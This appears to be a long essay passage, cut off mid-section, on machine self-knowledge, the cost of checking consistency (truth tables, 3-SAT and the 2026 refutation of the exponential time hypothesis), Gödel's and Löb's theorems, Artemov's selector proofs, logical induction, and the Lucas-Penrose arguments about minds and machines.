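Smith points out that in 3-Lisp, the working records a debugging program reads are always true of the process it examines, because the process runs on those same records and changing them would change what it does. People have no such record to consult when they explain why they chose a photograph. Even in 3-Lisp, though, a record of the current step doesn't show whether the program will ever finish or whether its conclusions are correct.

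### What a robot can know about itself

McCarthy wanted robots to have much more self-knowledge than this. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he defines consciousness of self as a program having certain facts about its own mental processes. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review from the same year, gives examples. A robot should be able to notice that its battery is low, keep a journal of its past beliefs, observe its own intentions, remember how it reached a conclusion, and explain why it doesn't believe something.

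In one of McCarthy's examples, a robot considers whether it knows someone's telephone number. It can easily discover that it does, because it only has to find the number or work it out. Discovering that it doesn't is harder, because the robot must establish that the number doesn't follow from anything it believes. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything, including every possible telephone number. To rule the number out, the robot therefore has to be sure that its beliefs are consistent, and Gödel showed that a system can't fully establish its own consistency from within. McCarthy's solution is for the robot to conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them.

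McCarthy applied the same idea to consciousness in general in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He saw no logical problem with a conscious machine as long as it doesn't claim to guarantee answers to two kinds of question, "Will I ever...?" and "Are my thoughts consistent?" The impossible predictor shows why the first kind is a problem. People can't guarantee the answers either, so the restriction seems minor. He even thought programs could be much more conscious of their mental states than people are, though he added that researchers still lacked the right concepts for describing human-level consciousness.

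Penrose seems to think that no program can do what mathematicians do when they step back from a formal system and observe what it can't prove. Doyle replies that programmers can automate many such observations as easily as ordinary rules of deduction. For example, a program can take a system's rules, write down the sentence "this system is consistent", and add it as a new axiom. Choosing which observations to make is difficult, but Doyle thinks it is no harder in practice than choosing which ordinary deductions to make. Neither he nor McCarthy says that the new axiom has to be true, and it is false if the original system was inconsistent.

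### Is this understanding?

The obvious objection to Minsky is that self-reference this easy to build isn't understanding. The Python program would fill in and print a recipe for soup in the same way. Minsky didn't claim that quoting oneself is enough for consciousness. He suggested, while admitting he might be wrong, that its most prominent aspect is the ability to work with descriptions of one's own recent mental activity. But his argument about how easy self-reference is to build conflates quotation with reflection. Quotation takes almost no effort, but it is reflection that makes the risk worth taking, and Smith's requirements show that reflection takes a good deal more work. This doesn't justify the ban on self-reference, since a machine that can't refer to itself can't reflect either.

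A more general objection from the philosopher John Searle would also apply to FOL and 3-Lisp. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man understands nothing in the exchange, and Searle concludes that a computer following a program understands nothing either. On this view, a robot could process the sentence "my battery is low" without understanding that the sentence was about a battery or about the robot.

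McCarthy answers that the man corresponds to the computer's hardware, which nobody expects to understand anything. He asks whether the program can use facts to do much the same things as a person who understands them. A robot that goes to its charger when it registers "my battery is low" passes this test in a small way. Searle wouldn't accept the test, because the man in the room would pass it too. But the test does identify a real failure. Smith mentions a drunk who lectures people on the evils of drink without realizing that he is talking about himself. A chatbot would fail in the same way if it told a visitor that language models often invent facts and then gave her a tram timetable it had made up.

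## Why is consistency hard to check and to prove?

A robot that can list all its beliefs still has to check whether they could all be true together. This is easy for a handful of beliefs, but for a few hundred, checking every combination of truth values would take longer than the age of the universe. If the beliefs contain words such as "every" and "some", no method works in all cases. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, although one logician now disputes how to interpret this result.

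### Cherniak's 138 beliefs

Suppose Maria believes three things about next Monday. If the museum is open, its café is open too. At least one of the two is open. The café is shut. Any two of these could be true together, so she would find nothing wrong by comparing them in pairs. A *truth table*, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic claims, exposes the conflict:

| Museum open? | Café open? | If the museum is open, so is the café | At least one is open | The café is shut |
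|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | True | False |
| No | No | True | False | True |

No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent.

A new belief can therefore agree with each old belief and still conflict with several of them together. Ten old beliefs form 1,023 combinations, and thirty form more than a billion. Maria could instead test all her beliefs at once, because if they could all be true together, so could any combination of them. But the truth table for that test doubles in length with every basic claim she adds.

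In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how few claims it takes to make a truth table too long to check for consistency. He imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it couldn't finish the table for 138 independent claims, which has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more claims, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

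Truth tables take the most work of any method, however. Programs called SAT solvers skip most of the lines. Once Maria has said that the café is shut, for example, they can ignore every line in which it is open. These programs often solve large problems quickly, but they still fail on some.

Consistency is also easier to prove than inconsistency. To prove that a set of beliefs is consistent, you need only one line of the truth table on which they are all true, and anyone given that line can check it quickly. To prove that the set is inconsistent, you have to show that every line fails, and there may be no short way to do that.

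Computer scientists study a standard version of this problem, *3-SAT*. Each belief offers three alternatives, such as "the museum is open, or the café is shut, or it is raining", and the question is whether all the beliefs could be true at once. According to *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes*, such problems have been central to the field since Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that 3-SAT is *NP-complete*. This means that its solutions are quick to check, and that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows whether a quick method for 3-SAT exists. This is the P versus NP question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists among the important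 open problems.

### A faster method that rarely helps

Until October 2026, many computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this *exponential time hypothesis* in 1999. It states that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps to solve the hardest problems with n basic claims. If c were 0.1, for instance, every ten additional claims would double this minimum.

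The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that eventually needs fewer steps than 2^(cn), however small c is. An internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's models independently refuted the hypothesis too, and both companies' proofs exist in Lean. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's version is proportional to

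n × log log n ÷ √(log n).

The part after the first n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 basic claims and doesn't fall to a half until the number of basic claims has 78 digits.

The discovery therefore makes no difference to Maria. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's method searches through all the possibilities unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 basic claims and beliefs, which is more than any computer could store. His calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's method. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's method gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many claims. P versus NP remains open.

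Cherniak thought that philosophers who demand full consistency overlook how human memory works. Memory divides beliefs into loosely connected groups, and people are less likely to connect beliefs from different groups. Maria might keep what she knows about museums apart from what she knows about public holidays, and so never notice that the two conflict. Dividing beliefs this way spares her an impossible amount of checking, but it leaves some contradictions undetected.

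### No test for "every" and "some"

A truth table requires a finite number of basic claims. Consider these three statements about a building:

- Every room has another room somewhere above it.
- Anything above a room is also above everything below that room.
- No room is above itself.

Some sets of statements about a building are consistent, but only a building with infinitely many rooms makes them all true. A program that tried buildings with one room, then two, then three, would never find one that worked.

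*First-order logic* is the logic of "every" and "some". Gödel proved in 1930 that if a set of first-order statements is inconsistent, a finite proof derives a contradiction from it. A program that works through all possible proofs will therefore eventually find a contradiction in any inconsistent set. But if the set is consistent, the program may run forever, and someone watching it can't tell whether it will find a contradiction later.

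In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine whether every set of first-order statements is consistent. Suppose we describe a computer program in first-order statements and add the statement that it never stops. If the program does stop, the description contradicts the added statement. If it never stops, the statements are consistent. A test for consistency would therefore tell us which programs stop. No test can do that, for the same reason that no predictor can be right about every program.

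This rules out a general test, but some individual systems can still be proved consistent. The toy system that proves that 0, 2 and 4 are even is obviously consistent, because it never proves a denial. Mathematicians care much more about systems that contain arithmetic.

### A true sentence without a proof

The standard system is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. It has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, along with a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and every number passes it on to the next, then all numbers have it. Gödel's numbering lets us construct a sentence G in the language of PA that is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it. His first incompleteness theorem follows in three steps:

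1. Suppose PA proves G. Checking a proof is a calculation, and PA can reproduce any such calculation, so PA also proves that a proof of G exists. But that is the denial of G, so PA is inconsistent.
2. If PA is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G. This is exactly what G states, so G is true.
3. Suppose PA proves the denial of G, which states that some number is the code of a proof of G. No number is, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, this can't happen.

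A sound system of arithmetic thus leaves at least one true sentence unproved. The third step needs more than consistency, because a consistent system could prove that some number codes a proof of G while also proving, for each particular number, that it doesn't. Rosser later constructed a different sentence that a system can neither prove nor disprove as long as it is consistent (Cheng, 2019, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*).

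Cheng also uses Gödel's construction to show that no program can separate consistent systems of arithmetic from inconsistent ones. If one could, we could build a machine that goes through every system, skips the inconsistent ones, and writes down, for each consistent one, a true sentence that the system can't prove. Everything the machine writes is true, so its own output is a consistent system, and the machine will eventually reach it. The machine must then write down a sentence that isn't in its output, which is a contradiction.

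Gödel's second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out the first two steps inside PA. This gives a proof in PA that if PA is consistent, then G is true. If PA could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. But a consistent PA doesn't prove G, so it can't prove its own consistency.

The theorem also applies to set theory and to any other system with enough arithmetic whose axioms a machine can recognise. Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as a new axiom doesn't help, because the new system can't prove its own consistency either. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent. If a system covered by the theorem did prove its own consistency, the proof would show that the system was inconsistent.

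Mathematicians can still prove a system consistent from outside, but every such proof has to assume something that the system itself doesn't prove. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction along an ordering much longer than 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA can't prove that this induction works, so anyone who doubts PA may doubt the induction too. For a similar reason, the consistency proof for Lean's checker con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent.

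### Vouching for one's own proofs

PA might at least be able to prove that its proofs are reliable. For a given sentence A, this would mean proving "if PA proves A, then A". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA can do this only when it already proves A. The argument uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves A, then A".
2. Add the denial of A to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA doesn't prove A, since otherwise A would be true.
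3. PA fails to prove A exactly when adding the denial of A causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. The denial of A contradicts PA, so PA proves A.

If a program that reasons in PA reports that it has proved A but doesn't show the proof, even an identical copy of the program has no general way to justify accepting A. Given the proof, the copy can check it line by line and then prove A itself.

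Löb's theorem also answers Leon Henkin's question of whether PA proves the sentence "PA proves this sentence". Within PA, the sentence is equivalent to the claim that PA proves it, so PA proves that if the sentence is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the sentence, which makes it true.

What seems to be a much simpler argument that PA is consistent can't be carried out in PA. The argument is that PA's axioms are true, its rules lead from truths only to truths, and 0 = 1 isn't true, so PA can't prove 0 = 1. To carry this out in PA, we would need a formula of arithmetic that picks out the true sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give us a sentence that is true exactly when the formula doesn't pick it out, and so true exactly when it isn't true.

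Gödel constructed a formula that picks out the sentences PA proves. Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of PA picks out the true ones, so truth and provability in PA must differ. This is another way to show that if PA is sound, it leaves some truths unproved. PA can still define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity.

### The knower paradox

In 1960 David Kaplan and Montague worked out a precise version of the paradox about the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". They arrived at it by simplifying a puzzle about a prisoner whose judge tells him that he won't know the day of his hanging in advance. Suppose a robot can construct the sentence "The robot doesn't know this sentence", and that we make three assumptions:

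- Whatever the robot knows is true.
- The robot knows that whatever it knows is true.
- The robot knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

These assumptions lead to a contradiction:

1. As before, the robot can't know the sentence, because whatever it knows is true. The sentence is therefore true.
2. Apart from logic and the way the sentence is built, the argument so far has used only the assumption that whatever the robot knows is true. The robot knows this too, so it knows what follows from it, including the sentence.
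3. The robot therefore both knows the sentence and doesn't know it.

The robot needs to follow only this one short argument for the problem to arise. It doesn't have to know every logical consequence of what it knows, which no person or machine does. And it would be strange to build a robot that was consistent only because it couldn't follow the argument.

PA suggests a better answer. We can count whatever PA proves as knowledge. Then whatever follows logically from what is known is also known, and if PA is sound, everything known is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA can't prove that whatever it proves is true. A robot built in the same way could be perfectly reliable, but it couldn't know that it was. This restriction is easier to accept for beliefs, since the historian who admits in her preface that some of her claims are false doesn't believe that everything she believes is true.

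The paradox supports Minsky's view that consistency is harder to achieve than self-reference. The three assumptions are compatible in a simple modal logic, where no sentence can refer to itself. They contradict each other only once the robot can construct sentences that refer to themselves, an ability that a programmer can add with almost no effort.

### One derivation at a time

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the formula it concerns, "for every number x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", correctly expresses consistency.

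His reason is that PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and also of larger structures, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on plus extra "numbers" greater than all of these. Since PA can't prove the consistency formula, the formula must be false in some larger structure, where one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. That number doesn't correspond to a real proof, because real proofs are finite and have ordinary numbers as codes. Artemov concludes that the formula requires more than consistency, which concerns only real proofs.

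Artemov proposes to replace the formula with an endless series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. He proves the series with a *selector proof*, which consists of a program and a single finite proof in PA. The program, called the selector, takes any number n and writes out a PA proof of the statement about n. The finite proof shows that the selector always succeeds. Artemov thinks that mathematicians use such proofs all the time. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is always a polynomial, they give a recipe for calculating the product of any pair and show that the recipe works.

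Given any PA derivation, his selector for consistency works like this:

1. It calculates how complex the formulas in the derivation are.
2. It takes a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity, which Tarski's theorem allows.
3. It proves, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true by this definition.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 isn't true by this definition, so the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1.

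Artemov's earlier *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) sketches a similar selector that relies on axioms instead of truth. Any derivation uses only finitely many of PA's infinitely many axioms, and for each finite set of these axioms, PA can prove that the set is consistent. Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends this approach to set theory and many other systems.

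This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the selector needs more and more axioms as derivations get longer and more complex. If some finite selection of axioms were enough for every derivation, PA could prove the ordinary consistency formula, which the theorem rules out. In Artemov's view, the theorem rules out only proofs that rely on such a finite selection.

Critics object that a selector proof establishes only that, for every n, PA *proves* that n isn't the code of a contradiction. To conclude that no n is the code of a contradiction, we have to assume that what PA proves is true, and Löb's theorem shows that PA can't justify this assumption in general. Artemov answers that PA can draw this conclusion for any particular n, because it can check the proof that the selector gives for that n. This is correct, but it is like the program that accepts A only after its copy has supplied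 the proof. We don't need a selector to check a particular derivation, since we can read its last line and see whether it is 0 = 1, and the question of whether arithmetic is consistent is about all derivations at once.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA has a selector proof of a system's consistency exactly when PA can prove "if PA is consistent, then so is that system". For PA itself, this condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which would be true of any system. Gadsby takes no side on whether Artemov has proved consistency, but finds selector proofs useful in their own right. For example, PA can't prove the single statement that all *Goodstein sequences*, which can grow enormously before falling to zero, do reach zero, but it has a selector proof of it.

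Some selectors would succeed even for an inconsistent system. Riki Heck's *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) considers any system T with a little arithmetic and any number n. If n isn't the code of a contradiction in T, a calculation shows this, and T can reproduce the calculation. If n is the code of a contradiction, T proves everything. Either way, T proves that n isn't the code of a contradiction, even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Grobner describes an explicit selector that uses the same trick.

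Heck was responding to an early version of the argument, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Artemov objected that Heck had criticised a notion of consistency that Artemov himself rejected. Heck answered that the paper's proof was just an informal version of a proof about that notion. In his 2026 paper, Artemov excludes trick selectors by requiring an informal proof that the system is consistent. Formalising that proof in PA then checks that it uses no outside assumptions. He admits that deciding what counts as a real proof takes informal judgement, but points out that Gödel's theorem needs such judgement too. For example, PA proves an artificial consistency formula based on Rosser's work, but logicians dismiss it because it doesn't express consistency properly.

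In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, Chow (2019) doubted that the idea was new, although he hadn't worked through the details. He recalled that Michael Detlefsen had argued for the same conclusion long ago, relying heavily on Rosser's formulas, but Chow hadn't found the argument convincing.

Another problem with Artemov's complaint about extra numbers is that it applies to every sentence of PA that begins "for every number", including "every number is even or odd". These sentences also cover the extra numbers in those larger structures, but we don't usually conclude that PA can't express that ordinary numbers are even or odd. If the variables stand for ordinary numbers, as they normally do, the consistency formula means exactly that PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

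Selector proofs are mathematically sound, and the dispute is about what should count as proving consistency. Artemov's proof shouldn't reassure someone who seriously doubts PA, because it uses PA to show that the selector succeeds. The method's reach is also limited. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom.

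### Odds on unproved theorems

A reasoner that can't check or prove its own consistency could still aim to become more consistent over time. A mathematician who was 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 was incoherent by the strict standard, which requires certainty about every theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a more lenient standard for reasoners that need time to discover what follows from what.

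"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical sentences. A ticket pays €1 if its sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's degree of belief. Every day a separate program proves more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. The traders are all the programs that can choose their bets reasonably quickly. The reasoner meets the paper's standard, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

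Unlike the Dutch book argument, this standard allows traders to win some money, but they can't keep winning from the same mistake. If the tickets for a sentence and its denial kept selling for €1.05 together, a trader could sell a pair every day forever, eventually paying out €1 on each pair and keeping five cents. The combined price must therefore approach €1.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices in such a market converge and that their limits are fully coherent. The price of every provable sentence approaches €1. It often gets close well before anyone has found a proof, because some trader bets on a pattern in earlier theorems.

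Self-reference causes much less trouble here than in the knower paradox. Suppose every day the market offers a sentence stating that the sentence's own price that day is below 80 cents. Traders would buy the sentence if its price were clearly below 80 cents, because it would be true, and sell it if its price were clearly above, because it would be false. Over time the price gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can profit.

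A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic (PA) is still subject to Gödel's theorem, but it can assign a reasonable probability to PA's consistency. It becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than a million symbols, then a billion, and so on for any computable sequence of limits. The probability it assigns to PA being consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency (assuming PA is sound).

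Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to build a logical inductor, but their algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Their theorems also don't specify how long a given probability will take to become reasonable. On any particular day, the inductor could still give a sentence 70% and its denial 50%, even though the two should add up to 100%.

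## Do Gödel's theorems show that human mathematicians outdo machines?

A consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own Gödel sentence, yet anyone who follows Gödel's proof seems able to see that the sentence is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that the human mind is not a machine, and Penrose later defended similar arguments in two books. Most logicians reject them. The arguments work only if people are consistent and know that they are, and Gödel's theorems don't show either.

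### Lucas's challenge

Lucas imagines a game. Someone who believes that the mind is a machine goes first and names a particular machine. Lucas then has to find something that a person can do and this machine can't:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If this system is consistent, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine can't produce that sentence as true.
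3. The system is consistent, since an inconsistent one would be a poor model of the human mind. **(This step assumes that people are consistent.)**
4. A person can follow Gödel's proof and see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine isn't a complete model of the mind. The same goes for every other machine.

The opponent can add the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom, but this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way. Lucas replies that one failure is enough, because he wants to show that minds and machines differ, not that minds are superior. He grants that a machine might do better than people in nearly every other respect.

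In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, that the argument seems to hold Lucas and the machine to different standards. Neither of them can prove the sentence from the machine's axioms by the machine's rules. Lucas can at best give an informal proof that starts from other premises, and a machine might be able to do the same. Lucas could answer that the formal system in step 1 should include everything the machine ever asserts, including its informal arguments. But the more the system includes, the harder it is for anyone to tell whether it is consistent.

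Gödel's proof shows only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, gives the example of NF, a version of set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed. For decades logicians could write down a sentence of arithmetic that was true exactly when NF was consistent, but they couldn't tell whether it was true, even though they were looking at the system from outside.

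### Are people consistent, and could they know it?

Lucas knew of two objections about consistency. The logician Hartley Rogers argued that people can't establish their own consistency, so they can't be sure that the Gödel sentence of a machine that matches them is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas couldn't find a truth that the machine fails to prove.

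Lucas answers Putnam that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the statements, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both. Many of the fingerprint examiners' errors fit this description, but Frege adopted Basic Law V as a principle. As Lucas would expect, Frege gave up his system once Russell found the contradiction, but by then it had been inconsistent for years. Resolving to remove every contradiction one finds doesn't remove those that are still undetected.

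Lucas also argues that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people don't. This argument would work if people drew every conclusion that classical logic allows, but Maria never inferred from her contradictory beliefs that there are trees on the moon. Computers don't have to draw every such conclusion either. McDermott, the computer scientist who called inconsistency an unavoidable bug, describes a program that doesn't in *Penrose is Wrong* (1995). It answers "false" to "The earth is flat" and "true" to "The earth is not flat", but replies "P and not-P" to any other statement P. It contradicts itself constantly and still never says that the earth is flat. Although the statements it prints are inconsistent, the rules that run the program are consistent, since they never put the computer in two states at once.

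Lucas considers a machine designed to limit the damage from its contradictions. Whenever it proves both a statement and its denial, it rejects the one with the longer proof. He thinks this would be irrational, because a form of argument can't be valid only when its conclusion is convenient. By that standard, Minsky's mathematician, who declines to take the step that leads to a paradox, is guilty of special pleading. Yet people sometimes have good reason to refuse a valid step, as the historian does when she won't conclude that her book has no errors. Even if Lucas were right about how people *ought* to reason, they might still be machines that reason badly.

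In 1976 Lucas suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* answers that people could need this assumption and still be inconsistent.

Lucas argues, against Rogers, that Gödel ruled out only proofs of a system's consistency within the system itself. He says a mind can use informal arguments from outside the system, and he later cited Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent. But the outside argument has to be consistent too. People can examine Peano arithmetic from outside it, but it isn't clear what it would mean for them to examine their own minds from outside.

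Lucas's favourite defence is that he doesn't need to establish the machine's consistency himself, because his opponent vouches for it by proposing the machine as a model of the mind. Krajewski replies that no mechanical method can separate consistent machines from inconsistent ones. Requiring the opponent to propose only consistent machines therefore assumes that the opponent has an ability no machine has, and whether people have any such ability is the question in dispute.

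### Slips and unassailable truths

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes but thinks these don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them by their own standards. For him, only the results they regard as "unassailable" count. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he imagines a robot mathematician that marks such results with a star. The robot may make mistakes elsewhere, but he expects the starred statements to come from a sound system, to which Gödel's theorem applies.

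Minsky objected that people can believe false ideas, so human mathematical understanding needn't be consistent. People can be wrong even about ideas they feel sure of, so a star, which records how confident the robot is, doesn't guarantee that the robot is right. McDermott's example is Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when someone exposed a mistake in it, though the theorem turned out to be true.

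Penrose can answer that they did correct it in the end. But if a corrected result was never unassailable, nobody can tell which of today's results are. McDermott asks what the star would correspond to in practice. Publication in a good journal isn't enough, and neither is a century without a correction, since some errors have survived longer. He complains that Penrose wants unassailability to be both informal and guaranteed accurate. Even a formal check doesn't quite guarantee accuracy, since two proof checkers accepted the worthless disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

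Turing had drawn a different lesson from such theorems in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent, but that the theorems don't show how intelligent a machine could be if it isn't presented as infallible. If mathematicians are allowed to make mistakes and correct them, it seems only fair to give machines the same allowance.

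Rogers had suggested a machine of this kind. It could adopt an unproved conjecture as an axiom, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop it if it led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that the machine would need definite rules for choosing conjectures, and that Gödel's method would apply to those rules. That doesn't follow, because the theorem is about systems that never withdraw a statement once they have proved it. If a machine can withdraw statements, there may be no machine that could list the ones it never withdraws. In 1995 Putnam similarly objected to Penrose that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that can withdraw statements they had accepted as proved.

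### The trouble with trusting yourself

Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect a machine and verify that it is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it near the end of a long chapter and thought it much better than the first. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a mathematician knows that a formal system F captures all her reasoning.
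2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound.
3. If she adds the true statement "I am F" to F, the enlarged system is sound too.
4. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true.
5. The enlarged system can't prove this sentence. But it consists of F and the knowledge that she is F, so it should capture everything she can work out.
6. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture her reasoning.

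Penrose blames the assumption that her reasoning fits a formal system. Chalmers blames her certainty that she is sound. To show this, he leaves the formal system out and derives a contradiction from the certainty alone. Suppose a reasoner knows basic arithmetic, can draw simple conclusions, and always recognises what it believes. It is also certain that it never believes a contradiction. As in the knower paradox, it can construct a sentence about itself, here a sentence G that amounts to "I don't believe G":

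1. If the reasoner believed G, it would recognise this and so believe that it believed G. But G says the opposite, so it would believe a contradiction.
2. The reasoner can work this out for itself. Since it is certain that it never believes a contradiction, it concludes that it doesn't believe G.
3. This is exactly what G says, so the reasoner now believes G.
4. It recognises that too. It therefore believes both that it believes G and that it doesn't.

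The derivation is valid and doesn't depend on whether the reasoner is a machine. Someone could reject the assumption that the reasoner always recognises what it believes, since people often don't. But Penrose's argument relies on reasoners with much the same abilities, so rejecting the assumption wouldn't help him.

This derivation came out of discussions between Chalmers and McCullough, whose *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995) gives an example from mathematics. It adds every true statement of arithmetic to the usual axioms of set theory. No machine could list all these axioms, so the resulting theory is not mechanical. Yet it can't prove its own consistency either, because it can still express which statements it proves. McCullough concludes that Penrose's reasoning would rule out any mathematical description of the mind, not just a computational one. Penrose doesn't want that conclusion,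 since he hopes that a new physics will explain consciousness.

Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if we consider only statements that a particular program never stops. A hypothetical oracle could announce all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, but no machine could, because it would have to determine which programs stop. The oracle can trust itself without contradiction, since "the oracle doesn't announce this sentence" isn't about whether a program stops, so the oracle never has to announce or reject it. A machine can't avoid the problem as easily, because "this machine never announces a contradiction" is a statement of the restricted kind. It means that a program searching the machine's output for contradictions would never stop.

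This reply shows that trusting oneself isn't always contradictory, but it doesn't show that people resemble the oracle. Chalmers notes that it is tempting to ask why F couldn't reason in the same way, and I think that is a good question. Suppose F captures a robot's reasoning, and the robot trusts itself as much as Penrose trusts himself. It supposes that it is F, arrives at the contradiction, and concludes that it isn't F. All its announcements about programs could still be true, because "I am not F" isn't one of them. The robot would be wrong about what it is, and people can't tell from Penrose's argument that they aren't in the same position.

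### Which machine am I?

Benacerraf also argued that people might be machines without being able to find out which ones. Their program could be so complicated that nobody would understand it well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered in 1968 that if we know nothing about which machine we are, the claim that we are machines has no content. He later added that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help him find the Gödel sentence.

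With enough help, a mathematician might get a complete printout of the program. But as Putnam pointed out, people can have every line of a large program in front of them and still not know what it will do. Penrose thinks mathematicians would at least recognise the axioms as true and the rules as valid, because they wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain wouldn't look like a neat list of axioms and rules. One could convert it into such a list, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself.

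Penrose wrote in 1989 that an algorithm too obscure for us to verify "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", because mathematicians build their proofs from simple and obvious steps. This describes published proofs well, but it doesn't follow that the mental process of finding those steps is also simple and obvious.

Krajewski imagines robots that evolve on the moon until one of them, Luke, has exactly the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Neither could establish that their abilities matched. Lucas could say that Luke's Gödel sentence is true if Luke is consistent, and Luke could say the same about Lucas. Luke would probably be tempted to conclude that he was better than any human being.

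### A sentence for Lucas

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument a kind of "logical conjuring-trick". He showed that it also works against Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts this sentence, he contradicts himself. So if he is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true. Other people can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that hardly proves that Lucas has a different kind of mind from theirs.

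Lucas's defenders answer that he can see that the sentence is true even if he can't assert it. In a thought experiment by McCullough, this reply works at first but later fails. Somebody who always answers truthfully has two buttons, "yes" and "no", and an experimenter asks whether she will press "no". Pressing either one would give a wrong answer, so she presses neither. She knows that the right answer is "no", but she can't give it.

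Now the experimenter replaces the buttons with a probe that reads her beliefs, and asks whether the "no" light will flash. If she believes that it won't, it flashes. If she believes that it will, the "yes" light flashes instead. Either way she is wrong, so if all her beliefs are true, she can have no opinion on the question, and the "no" light stays off. Everyone watching can know this, but she can't, however intelligent she is. If she reasons from the assumption that her beliefs are always true, she makes a mistake.

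### What happens to anyone who always plays the game

Krajewski turned Lucas's argument into a theorem about Lucas. Suppose he has a systematic way of answering his opponents that meets three conditions:

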